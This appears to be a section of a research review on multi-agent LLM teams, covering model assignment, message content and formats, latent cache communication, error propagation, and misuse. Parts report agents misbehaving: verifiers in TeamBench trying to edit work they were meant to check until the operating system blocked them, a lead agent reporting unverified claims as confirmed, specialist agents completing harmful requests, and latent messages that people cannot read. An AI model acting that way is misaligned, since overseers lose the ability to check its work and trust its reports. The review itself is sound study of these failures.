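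The centralised teams attempted five benchmarks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, calling software functions, programming, and multi-hop questions. The score is the average percentage solved. Cost is the number of tokens, in millions, weighted by each model's price. An automatic method tuned the prompts in every row except the first.

| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain prompt | 66.7 | 31.5 |
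| Single agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Team, all Qwen3.5-4B | 60.4 | 6.1 |
| Team, all Qwen3.5-27B | 68.2 | 47.4 |
| Team, all DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 208.3 |
| Team, a model chosen for each seat | 70.4 | 30.9 |

The mixed team's main advantage over the all-Pro team was its cost, which was 85 per cent lower. It scored 0.6 points more, a negligible difference. Cai and colleagues tried five structures, and the mixed team was cheaper in all of them and scored higher in four. In the fifth, which was decentralised, it scored 0.4 points lower, while the cost fell from 240 million to 60 million.

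Against the more demanding baseline, a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt, the mixed team scored 2.1 points higher on average at almost the same cost. It led by 7 points on mathematics, 4.5 on science and 3.6 on multi-hop questions, but trailed by 0.6 on function calls and 3.8 on programming. Other studies also found that teams struggle with programming, so builders of coding agents shouldn't expect a better choice of models to make a team beat a single agent.

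In these assignments, agents that processed or summarised information most often ran on Qwen3.5-9B (43.5 per cent), while agents that reasoned or checked results most often ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (45.5 per cent). When Cai and colleagues tuned the prompts before picking the models, the score fell to 66.4 and the cost doubled, probably because a prompt written for one model doesn't suit another.

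UniMASO tuned each team on 50 questions drawn from the set later used to test it, with the answers removed, which could have inflated these results. Cai and colleagues checked this for mathematics by tuning on a different collection of problems. Accuracy fell only from 82.4 to 81.3 per cent, still above the all-Pro team's 78.1, so the advantage in mathematics doesn't come from having seen the questions.

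UniMASO gives each agent the same model for every question of a given kind. Other systems choose models separately for each question. MasRouter, for example, picks them according to the task and the agent's job, but doesn't change the prompts. Choosing for each question could save more, because no agent needs a strong model for an easy question, though making the choice also adds to the cost. Cai and colleagues compared UniMASO only with methods that tune prompts, so their results don't show which approach is better.

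## What should agents tell each other, and in what form?

An agent should send the facts that the next agent needs and doesn't already have. If it sends only a conclusion or a probability, the team can miss the correct answer even when every report is accurate. Fixed message formats make messages shorter, though their effect on accuracy is less certain. Models can also pass each other stored internal computations instead of text, which sometimes gives better answers, but people can't read those messages.

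### Content, format and transport

A communication protocol settles three things, shown here for a message from the filings agent in the merger team.

| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the message tells the recipient | The regulator objected in March and withdrew the objection in June |
| Format | How the sender arranges it | A sentence, or a form with fields for the finding, source and confidence |
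| Transport | What carries it to the recipient | Text over a network connection, or numbers copied from one model into another |

Published standards deal with the format and transport of messages. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The taxonomy by Sander and colleagues classifies nine such protocols by whom or what an agent communicates with, what kinds of data a message can hold, whether the connection keeps a record of the exchange, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message layout is. These standards don't determine what is worth saying, so a team can follow one and still send the orchestrator a report that omits a withdrawn objection.

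### Facts or probabilities

In November 2026, Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, set out three requirements for a message to be useful:

- Sufficiency: the kind of message used can carry the information that the answer depends on.
- Selection: the sender picks the relevant facts from everything it knows.
- Utilisation: the recipient draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

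Their simplest example shows how a message can be insufficient. A customer orders a connector of type A or type B, and the warehouse ships one of the two. All four combinations are equally likely. One agent knows the order, another knows the shipment, and the team must decide whether the two match.

| Ordered | Shipped | Match? | First agent's report | Second agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
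| A | A | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| A | B | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | B | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Each agent correctly reports 50 per cent in every row, because neither knows the other's half. A reader who receives only these numbers can therefore do no better than chance. If each agent instead sends the letter it knows, the reader can always work out the answer.

Chu and Shen measure this loss as the uncertainty that remains with the probability reports minus the uncertainty that remains with all the facts:

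Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Y is the correct answer, S is what every agent knows, P is the probability reports, U is the agents' private facts, and H is the remaining uncertainty. In the connector example, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so Δ is one bit, which is all the information in the answer.

Probabilities are enough when each agent's evidence bears on the answer separately. Suppose two agents monitor a machine. An inspection that both can see makes a fault 75 per cent likely, or 3 to 1. Each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and both sensors indicate a fault. A reading from such a sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5 per cent. Multiplying the two reports gives 49 to 1, but this counts the shared inspection twice. Dividing by the inspection's odds gives 49/3, or about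 16 to 1, which is the correct 94 per cent. With n agents the rule is

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_S^(n−1)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the agents' odds and O_S is the odds from the shared evidence alone. In a test with three sensors, this rule gave the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

The rule failed on a more detailed version of the connector task, in which a product also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. It answered 44 of 60 cases correctly. Always answering "incompatible" would have done about as well, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, a model answered all 60 correctly. The agents' probabilities were exact, so the rule's errors did not come from poor estimates. In the merger team, the filings agent should therefore send the terms of the regulator's decision,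 not just its estimate that the merger will succeed.

### Choosing what to send

An agent that holds a lot of information has to guess what the recipient needs, unless the recipient asks. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent knows an error code and another holds a manual with 16 or 64 codes, each marked as needing service or not. Without knowing the code, the manual's holder has to send the equivalent of the whole table, about 64 bits for 64 entries. If the other agent sends the code first, the question needs only six bits and the reply one.

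With delivered messages limited to 64 tokens, asking a question first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, for models of both 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without a question, a fixed rule filled the 64 tokens with seven entries. These included the right entry in only 29 cases, and correct guesses in other cases raised the number of correct answers to 74. When the larger model chose the entries itself, it sent 4.9 on average, included the right one in 19 cases, and got 69 answers correct.

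Compressing the table also worked. A code that packed four entries into each character fit all 64 entries into about 30 tokens, and the team then answered every sampled case correctly without a question. Asking first delivered fewer tokens than the fixed rule (28 compared with 61), but it took three model calls instead of one. Including its reasoning, the larger model used 12,203 tokens per case with a question and 4,680 without.

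A tight message budget can also make agents leave out facts they would otherwise send. In the product task, agents that spoke in turn answered 53 of 60 cases correctly with the larger model. The first speaker held three relevant facts, but it had room for only about 21 tokens and was guided to send at most two facts. In all seven errors, a necessary fact was missing. When the same agents each received an equal share of the budget and chose their facts separately, they answered all 60 cases correctly. Some agents in *PACE* also chose poorly what to send, leaving out criteria that only they had received even though their budget didn't force them to.

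### Using what arrives

A dense message leaves more work to the agent that reads it, so even a complete message can lead to a wrong answer. Chu and Shen compressed a 1,024-entry manual into fewer than 256 tokens and delivered all of it, along with the error code. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, and all 25 with up to 32,768. Asking first also gave 25 out of 25 with the smaller reasoning limit, but it used about eight times as many tokens in total.

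The procedure also depends on agents following it. With Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, the agent that knew the error code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did no better than sending entries blindly (35 correct against 37). The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader.

These tasks are artificial, and the models are small. Larger models might choose facts and decode tables better, so the exact success rates may not generalize. But larger models would lose just as much by exchanging only probabilities.

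### When each agent sees part of the world

In *MASBench* (October 2026), Chu, Yu and colleagues tested message rules and routing, which decides who receives a message and when. They published three tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation, and they scored the results by fixed rules instead of asking another model to judge them.

In the simplest task, two agents each held part of the evidence for a multi-hop question. They either talked freely or used three types of message, for requesting information, sharing evidence and giving the final answer. Averaged over five models, the message types raised the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 46.1 to 50.6. They also cut the conversation from about 700 tokens to 280. The score rose by under one point with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by seven points with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model.

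Message rules seemed to help far more when five agents had to find a 20-minute meeting slot without revealing their whole calendars. With free conversation and a record of which slots were available or rejected, they succeeded in 29 per cent of cases, averaged over four models. With message rules they succeeded in 58 per cent. But the rules also required the agents to search broadly, then propose candidate slots and then vote, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this procedure from the effect of the format.

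The third task does separate message rules from routing. Four to eight agents collect resources on a grid and carry them to warehouses, and each sees only the squares around it. All the agents in this comparison kept a record of what they had discovered. The table gives scores out of 100 and message tokens per game, averaged over four cheap models.

| How agents communicate | Score | Message tokens |
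|---|---|---|
| No messages | 45.0 | 0 |
| Free text to a random teammate | 46.9 | 4,370 |
| Fixed fields to a random teammate | 49.4 | 3,300 |
| Free text, and the agent decides whether and to whom to write | 51.6 | 2,990 |
| Fixed fields, and the agent decides whether and to whom to write | 53.3 | 1,930 |

Sending free text to a random teammate used the most tokens and added only about two points. Letting the agent decide whether a message was needed, and who should get it, added another four to five points. Fixed fields for the agent's position, observations and plans added about two points and shortened the messages by a quarter to a third. The token figures leave out the reasoning each agent did before writing, so they don't include the tokens used to decide whom to write to.

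Chu and colleagues also ran the role-playing framework CAMEL on a sample of the meeting tasks. It succeeded in 7 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 42 to 67 per cent for the system with a record and a negotiating procedure. A general framework may not supply the right rules for a particular job.

### Free text, labelled fields or JSON

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared formats more directly, but mainly to find out how well software could improve the agents' instructions under each one. They kept the task, team and roles fixed and varied only the message format. The merger finding could take these forms:

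| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Free text | The regulator objected in March but dropped the objection in June, so I think the merger will go ahead. |
| Semi-structured | Status: done. Summary: objection withdrawn. Evidence: notice of 12 June. Confidence: high. |
| Structured | `{"status": "completed", "objection": "withdrawn", "date": "06-12", "confidence": "high"}` |

Semi-structured messages have labelled fields that the agent fills with ordinary sentences. Structured messages use JSON, and some fields accept only a fixed set of values, so software can easily check them.

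The teams consisted of copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with extended thinking switched off. They worked on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and programming problems from LiveCodeBench in four collaboration structures. Bai and Shi then tried two automatic optimisers for rewriting each agent's instructions. In GEPA, a larger model reads records of earlier attempts and revises the prompts. MIPRO searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

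| Format | Original instructions | After GEPA | After MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 21.1 | 22.8 (+1.6) | 21.3 (+0.1) |
| Semi-structured | 18.6 | 21.0 (+2.4) | 23.4 (+4.8) |
| Structured | 17.9 | 22.1 (+4.3) | 24.1 (+6.3) |

The gains of 1.6, 2.4 and 4.3 points measure how much tuning helped under each format, not how much better each format is. Before tuning, free text was the best format and JSON the worst. Tuning with GEPA brought JSON level with free text. JSON came out ahead only with MIPRO, by 2.9 points, and that lead shrinks to about one point if the decentralised team's results on HotpotQA are excluded. There, tuning raised the score from 28 to 48 per cent with JSON, but only from 29 to 33 with free text.

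Bai and Shi suggest that fixed fields help an improvement in one agent's instructions reach the others. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that JSON had more room to improve because the original instructions handled it badly. The results give builders who won't tune the instructions no reason to prefer JSON for accuracy. The message format also made little difference on programming problems, where tests check only the finished code.

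### Passing internal computations instead of text

A model that sends text has to turn its internal state into words, one token at a time, and the recipient has to process those words from the beginning. Latent communication skips the text and sends some of the numbers inside the model. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, groups them mainly by whether they send embeddings (the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model), hidden states (the output of one of the model's layers) or key-value caches.

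A key-value cache is a by-product of how a language model reads. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query q, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. A token whose key matches the query well contributes more to the average. The software stores all the keys and values in a cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them. If it copies this cache into a second model, that model's queries can use the text the first one processed, almost as if the second model had processed it too.

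Liu estimates that one token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of sending hidden states instead of text, because a text message contains many tokens and most of a hidden state's capacity may be irrelevant to the task.

Copies of the same model can exchange caches directly. Different models organise their caches differently, so the cache needs translating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, do this in five steps:

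1. The sending model reads its input but writes nothing.
2. The software removes the information about token positions from the keys, because each model encodes positions in its own way.
3. It pairs each layer of the receiver with a layer at a similar relative depth in the sender.
4. Small trained networks translate the keys and values, and learned weights set how much each group of them counts.
5. The software adds positions again in the receiver's own encoding.

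The researchers first trained the translator to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text. They then trained it to help the receiver answer correctly, showing the receiver the question half the time.

The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that receives messages from an 8-billion-parameter one. The translator was trained on GSM8K and on some types of problems similar to those in MATH-500, a harder math benchmark, but not on MMLU-Redux (exam questions) or MedQA (medical questions).

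| What the receiver gets | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.4 | 44.2 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Question and text message | 89.4 | 63.2 | 79.4 | 66.5 |
| Question and translated cache | 91.8 | 83.4 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Text message only | 28.0 | 69.4 | 25.2 | 22.9 |
| Translated cache only | 91.4 | 81.6 | 77.1 | 64.6 |

When the receiver could see the question, the cache beat text by 20 points on MATH-500 and by 2 on GSM8K, but text was slightly ahead on the two tests that the translator wasn't trained for. Across six pairs of Qwen3 models, text led on MMLU-Redux for all six and on MedQA for five. The cache needed less computation because the sender didn't have to write an explanation of about a thousand tokens. For this pair, the estimate is 8 trillion operations for the cache and 34 trillion for text, not counting the translation or the transfer.

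The cache's largest lead came when the receiver didn't see the question. With text messages, accuracy in that comparison was about 25 per cent on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give, so the messages evidently left out something essential, probably the question or its options. Forwarding the question would easily avoid this. The comparison shows that the cache preserves the input well, but it doesn't show that text can't.

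Chen and colleagues forwarded complete documents in a test with three agents. Two agents each read one of the documents needed for a question they had not yet seen, and the third then received the question. With senders of 8 billion parameters and a receiver of 4 billion, the third agent gave exactly the right answer in 56.0 per cent of cases when it received caches, 23.8 per cent when it received the full text of the documents and 35.9 per cent when it read everything itself. But the researchers had trained the translator on about 20,000 questions of this kind and did not train the receiver for the text versions, so some of the gain may come from practice on the task, including practice in giving answers in the expected form.

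Caches are also much larger than text. Chen and colleagues estimate that a message takes 27 to 30 megabytes as a cache and 3 to 4 kilobytes as text, a nearly 8,000-fold difference. Every new pair of models also needs its own trained translator.

### Does the receiver use the message?

A receiver can do better with a cache without using what the sender worked out, because training the connection can itself improve the receiver. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separate the two effects by giving the receiver a message that belongs to a different question:

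G = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

P = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with another question's message

G is the gain from the whole system, and P is the part that depends on getting the right message. With Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method for sending caches between different models, G was 15.4 points on a set of school science questions but P was only 0.4, so a message about an unrelated question helped almost as much as the right one.

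A stronger sender added little to accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, replacing the smallest sender with the largest raised the sender's own accuracy by 29.85 points, but that of the Cache-to-Cache system by only 3.54. In the method by Chen and colleagues, replacing an 8-billion-parameter sender with a 14-billion-parameter one also left the 4-billion-parameter receiver at about 78 per cent on the same test.

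In Draft-KV, Wu and colleagues' own method, the sender drafts an answer and passes on the part of its cache that forms while drafting. The receiver in this table is a very small model, with half a billion parameters, that scores 37.5 per cent on MMLU-Redux when working alone.

| Sender's parameters | Sender alone | Sender's draft as text | Draft-KV | Draft-KV, another question's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
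| 0.6 billion | 45.2 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 36.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 61.5 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 billion | 73.8 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 25.8 |
| 8 billion | 75.0 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 36.4 |

The content of the message clearly matters in Draft-KV, because the gain disappears when the receiver gets the wrong message, and a stronger sender raises the system's accuracy by about as much as the sender's own accuracy improves. But the system is only three points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter sender alone, so a builder could skip the small receiver with little loss. Draft-KV is more useful when the models hold different evidence. On HotpotQA, with the supporting facts divided between them, the 8-billion-parameter sender scored 35.2 per cent alone, the receiver 32.3, and the two together 42.5.

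*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) found the same dependence on missing information in LatentMAS, a system that passes caches between copies of one model. In one test, the sender saw a made-up list matching four names to four code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of a list that didn't give the answer, it got 23 to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. On standard mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could try to solve alone, using the cache from a different question changed accuracy by less than the 2.8-point gain over text reported for LatentMAS.

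Deleting the cache's contents isn't a good enough control. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the benefit came from having a normal cache, whichever question it belonged to. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses the same kind of swap and matches the lengths of the two messages so that length can't explain the result.

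### When people can't read the messages

Text messages also record how a team reached its answer. Someone who reads the filings agent's report can see that it mentions the regulator's objection but not the withdrawal, and can correct the agent's instructions. If the agents exchange caches, the same omission is hard to find among millions of numbers. Chu and Shen could trace seven wrong answers to missing facts because every message listed the facts it contained.

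Cheng and colleagues point out that passing caches also requires the sender and receiver to run compatible versions of a model, unless someone trains a translator between them. The system's builders need access to both models' internals too, which companies that sell models only as an online service don't normally give. Liu therefore recommends text where people need to oversee the work or where agents belong to different organisations. Internal states suit closely linked agents that run on compatible models, when speed matters and no user needs to see the exchange.

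Liu describes a common compromise in which agents exchange internal states and use text for final answers and justifications. The final text is readable, but readers can't see the earlier steps, where an agent may have dropped a fact. The justification may not reveal the omission, because the agent that writes it may never have received the fact.

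## How do errors spread through a team, and does its design contain them?

Errors spread mainly because agents accept each other's messages without checking the source. An orchestrator that compares several reports can catch some mistakes, but it becomes a weak point when a report arrives incomplete or not at all. Giving the team a second way to reach the original evidence protects it better against lost messages than changing the model does. No team structure is the safest against deliberate misuse in every setting.

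### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of team failures. It is based on traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts read 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 modes. A language model then labelled more traces, bringing the total to 1,642. The table gives each mode's percentage of all labelled failures.

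| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44) | Repeating a step (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8), losing the conversation's history (2.8), departing from the assigned role (1.5) |
| Misalignment between agents (32) | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent's input (1.9), withholding information (0.8) |
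| Verification (24) | Checking wrongly (9.1), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

Most of these failures could also happen to a single agent. The two that most clearly require a second agent, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from it, make up less than 3 per cent of the total. The systems ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which may explain why repeated steps and missed stopping points are so common.

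The shares of failures also depend on how the researchers collected and labelled the traces. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary, an earlier version of the paper attributed 42 per cent of failures to specification and 37 per cent to misalignment between agents. *Maat* (2026), which presents software for checking agents' handovers, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they differ between revisions of the paper.

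A design change can make a rare type of failure common. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult a stronger model. When the agents did not choose when to consult it, failed runs on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, contained many cases of ignored input.

### How far to trust the labels

Researchers measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

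κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The human experts behind MAST reached a kappa of 0.88. The language model agreed with them on 94 per cent of labels, but its kappa was only 0.77. Agreement of 94 per cent and a kappa of 0.77 imply a chance agreement of about 74 per cent, which is probably so high because most modes are absent from most traces.

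People agree less when failures are harder to label. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures using four categories. Their kappa was 0.574 for the exact set of categories, and all three blamed the same step in 74 per cent of cases. Recent automatic methods find the exact faulty step in only 21 to 43 per cent of failed runs, according to figures collected in *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

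A failure mode that often appears in failed runs may not have caused them, since it can also be common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both. Wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94 per cent of failed runs and 50 per cent of successful ones.

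### How one mistake travels

Zhang and colleagues borrow a model from factory engineering, where a badly cut part affects every later stage of assembly. In simplified form, the error after stage k is

xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + eₖ

where x is a list of errors of different kinds, F describes how much of each a stage passes on, and e is whatever new error the stage adds. In their example, a web-searching agent must find which two capitals of Southeast Asian countries are furthest apart, and it wrongly returns Jakarta and Bangkok. Suppose this gives a retrieval error of 1 and a reasoning error of 0.3. With the paper's illustrative F, the next stage keeps 90 per cent of the retrieval error and half the reasoning error, and converts 30 per cent of the retrieval error into new reasoning error. The retrieval error falls to 0.9 while the reasoning error rises to 0.45. A stage that looked up the capitals itself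 would have a much smaller F, and the mistake would fade.

Current agents rarely do that. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private files and tools. The study found 20 failure modes, many of which MAST doesn't cover because its systems each serve one owner.

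They found no run in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. One lead agent accepted text that a colleague had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. In other runs, an agent wrongly said it had no access to the web, and the rest of the team stopped trying to use it. Checks happened only where the software forced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and rejecting a mismatch.

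Such a team can be less reliable than its least reliable member, although Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that it is only as reliable as that member. If three agents each supply a necessary fact and each is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three facts are right only 73 per cent of the time. The researchers searched the runs with automatic tagging, which they acknowledge may have missed some failures, so finding no rechecking is strong evidence that agents don't usually recheck but doesn't prove that they never do.

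### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes.

Their task-level measure compares failure rates:

A(task) = (1 − team's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate)

For independent teams, the ratio of the team's failure rate to the single agent's is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 0.630/0.534 = 1.18, so they fail on 18 per cent more tasks than a single agent. The single agent already fails on more than half the tasks, so the ratio would be only 1.87 even if a team failed every time. The trace-level measure, which gives 17.2 and 4.4, uses the tokens in the traces to estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures.

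| Structure | Success rate, % | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues report a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, but among the four structures, only the independent team's average success rate gives a value in that range. The two measures also rank the structures differently. Decentralised teams fail least often but have the second-highest trace-level amplification.

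The trace-level measure is a poor guide to success. In the regression behind the 45 per cent rule, it had no significant effect of its own (coefficient 0.014, p = 0.658). Only its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant, and only under one of the two corrections. The measure is also hard to interpret for independent teams, which have by far the highest value even though they exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them.

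The types of error in the traces are better evidence that structure matters. The table shows their rates in per cent, with dashes where Kim and colleagues give no figure.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | – |
| Numerical errors that build up | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
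| Omitting facts already established | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
| Misunderstandings between agents | – | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

An orchestrator reduced omissions the most, probably because it receives all the reports and can notice when one lacks a fact that another contains. The hybrid team, which had the most links between agents, made more numerical errors than the baseline and had many more misunderstandings. Teams that checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average. Centralised teams still succeeded no more often than a single agent, so either the errors they caught made little difference to the final result or coordination overhead cancelled the gain.

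### When messages get lost or damaged

An orchestrator can only check reports that reach it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Some messages never arrived, while others arrived late, out of date, incomplete or with altered content. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration and software repair, and the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models.

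The table shows the share of runs that succeeded despite a fault. Among the runs that succeeded without the fault, the loss is the share that failed with it. The range of the loss covers the three models.

| Structure | Route of the worker's evidence | Success, % | Loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Worker → verifier → decision-maker | 3.3 | 96.5–97.2 |
| Hierarchical | Worker → supervisor | 3.2 | 96.5–97.2 |
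| Flat | As sequential, plus worker → decision-maker directly | 53.0 | 36.8–61.6 |

The flat structure is the sequential chain with a spare route that carries a second copy of the worker's evidence, rather than a team of equals. Its advantage therefore comes from redundancy. When the evidence failed to arrive by the main route, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When the fault came before the worker had passed on its evidence, the two rates differed by less than a point. Five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the handover that the spare route protects, so the gap between 53 and 3 per cent would be smaller if faults struck all stages equally often.

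Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the structure with changing the model on 1,408 matched cases, which included faults at different stages. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of the failed runs, while switching between the three models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. A better model can't recover evidence that never reached it. However, the experiment included no top model, and a stronger agent might notice that evidence was missing and ask again.

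In website administration, where an agent looks at one page of data after another, some teams recovered from a lost result because the agent soon fetched another. Of 110 such runs without a spare route, 82 received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received none failed.

Incomplete messages were more dangerous than missing ones because they looked normal. A message that never arrived at the final handover always caused a visible problem, but when only part of a message was missing, 76.2 per cent of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning. In one run, the verifier accepted a readable message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The spare route helped less with incomplete messages, and these silent failures made up about half of the flat team's remaining failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) likewise reports that faulty team runs often finish without signalling an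 error.

### Why an orchestrator is both a check and a weak point

Kim's and Zhou's results are compatible because they concern different faults. An orchestrator with three workers can compare a wrong report with the other two, but it can't do this with a missing report, and the other agents may not have the missing facts. Zhou's hierarchical team had only one worker, so its supervisor could not compare reports.

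Relying on single links makes a team more likely to lose information. Suppose an orchestrator needs three reports and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost. All three arrive with probability 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. If each report also travels by a second, equally reliable and independent route, the chance of losing it falls to 0.25 per cent, and all three arrive about 99 per cent of the time.

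Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding corrupted evidence again preserved the error, while fetching it again from the source could correct it. They tested two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 67.9 per cent, while checking the evidence and refetching it if necessary rescued the other 32.1 per cent. The two sets didn't overlap, so a builder needs both. Checking first also avoids unnecessary fetches, because the agent refetches evidence only when something is missing or inconsistent.

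Protection failed once the same fault reached every route. When the fault struck only the first handover, all 18 sequential runs succeeded with protection and none succeeded without it. When it also struck the repair messages, none succeeded even with protection. An orchestrator that can open the filings itself is therefore safer than one that can only ask the filings agent to repeat its report.

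Teams without an orchestrator also have weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team whose members criticised each other until a correct minority view disappeared, much as agents in debates give up right answers. In a sequential team, later agents stated a confident probability although no one had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

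### Misuse and manipulation

Structure also affects how much harm a team does when someone tries to misuse it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared 13 configurations by giving harmful requests to single agents and teams that worked in a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the systems completed when running on GPT-4o, an old model.

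| System | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with one general worker | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists, all linked | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Teams were more vulnerable than the single agent in most configurations, but the riskiest structure was the orchestrator with specialists in the browser and the chain in coding. The desktop figures come from only 44 tasks, so the difference between 4.5 and 15.9 per cent is five tasks.

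Hagag and colleagues think dividing roles weakens safety because a specialist sees only its own step and can't judge the purpose of the whole request. In browser tasks, agents that were all linked to one another could see the full request and refused more often. Dividing roles also slightly improved performance on harmless browser tasks, so a builder who tests only for success would miss the added risk.

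Shared memory did not reliably improve safety. Hagag and colleagues tested it by giving agents the whole history in two structures across the three settings. Safety improved consistently in one of the six combinations, worsened in two and showed no clear trend in three. Shared memory can help agents recognise a harmful pattern, but it can also help them complete the harmful task.

The model mattered more than the structure here, unlike in the experiment with damaged messages. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful tasks in any configuration, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7 per cent. In coding, GPT-5.4 completed none. When the orchestrator divided the work between two specialists, the share of harmful tasks completed by the two weakest models rose from 9 to 40 per cent for Qwen3-VL and from 27 to 42 per cent for Llama 70B.

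Hagag and colleagues tested only a malicious user, not an agent inside the team that an attacker has taken over. Other evidence suggests how design might limit the harm from such an agent. Role instructions alone are a weak barrier, since the verifiers in *TeamBench* often tried to edit work they were supposed to check until the operating system blocked them. The links between agents determine what a manipulated agent can learn, and in the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents often pasted whole private files into messages when the recipient needed a single fact.

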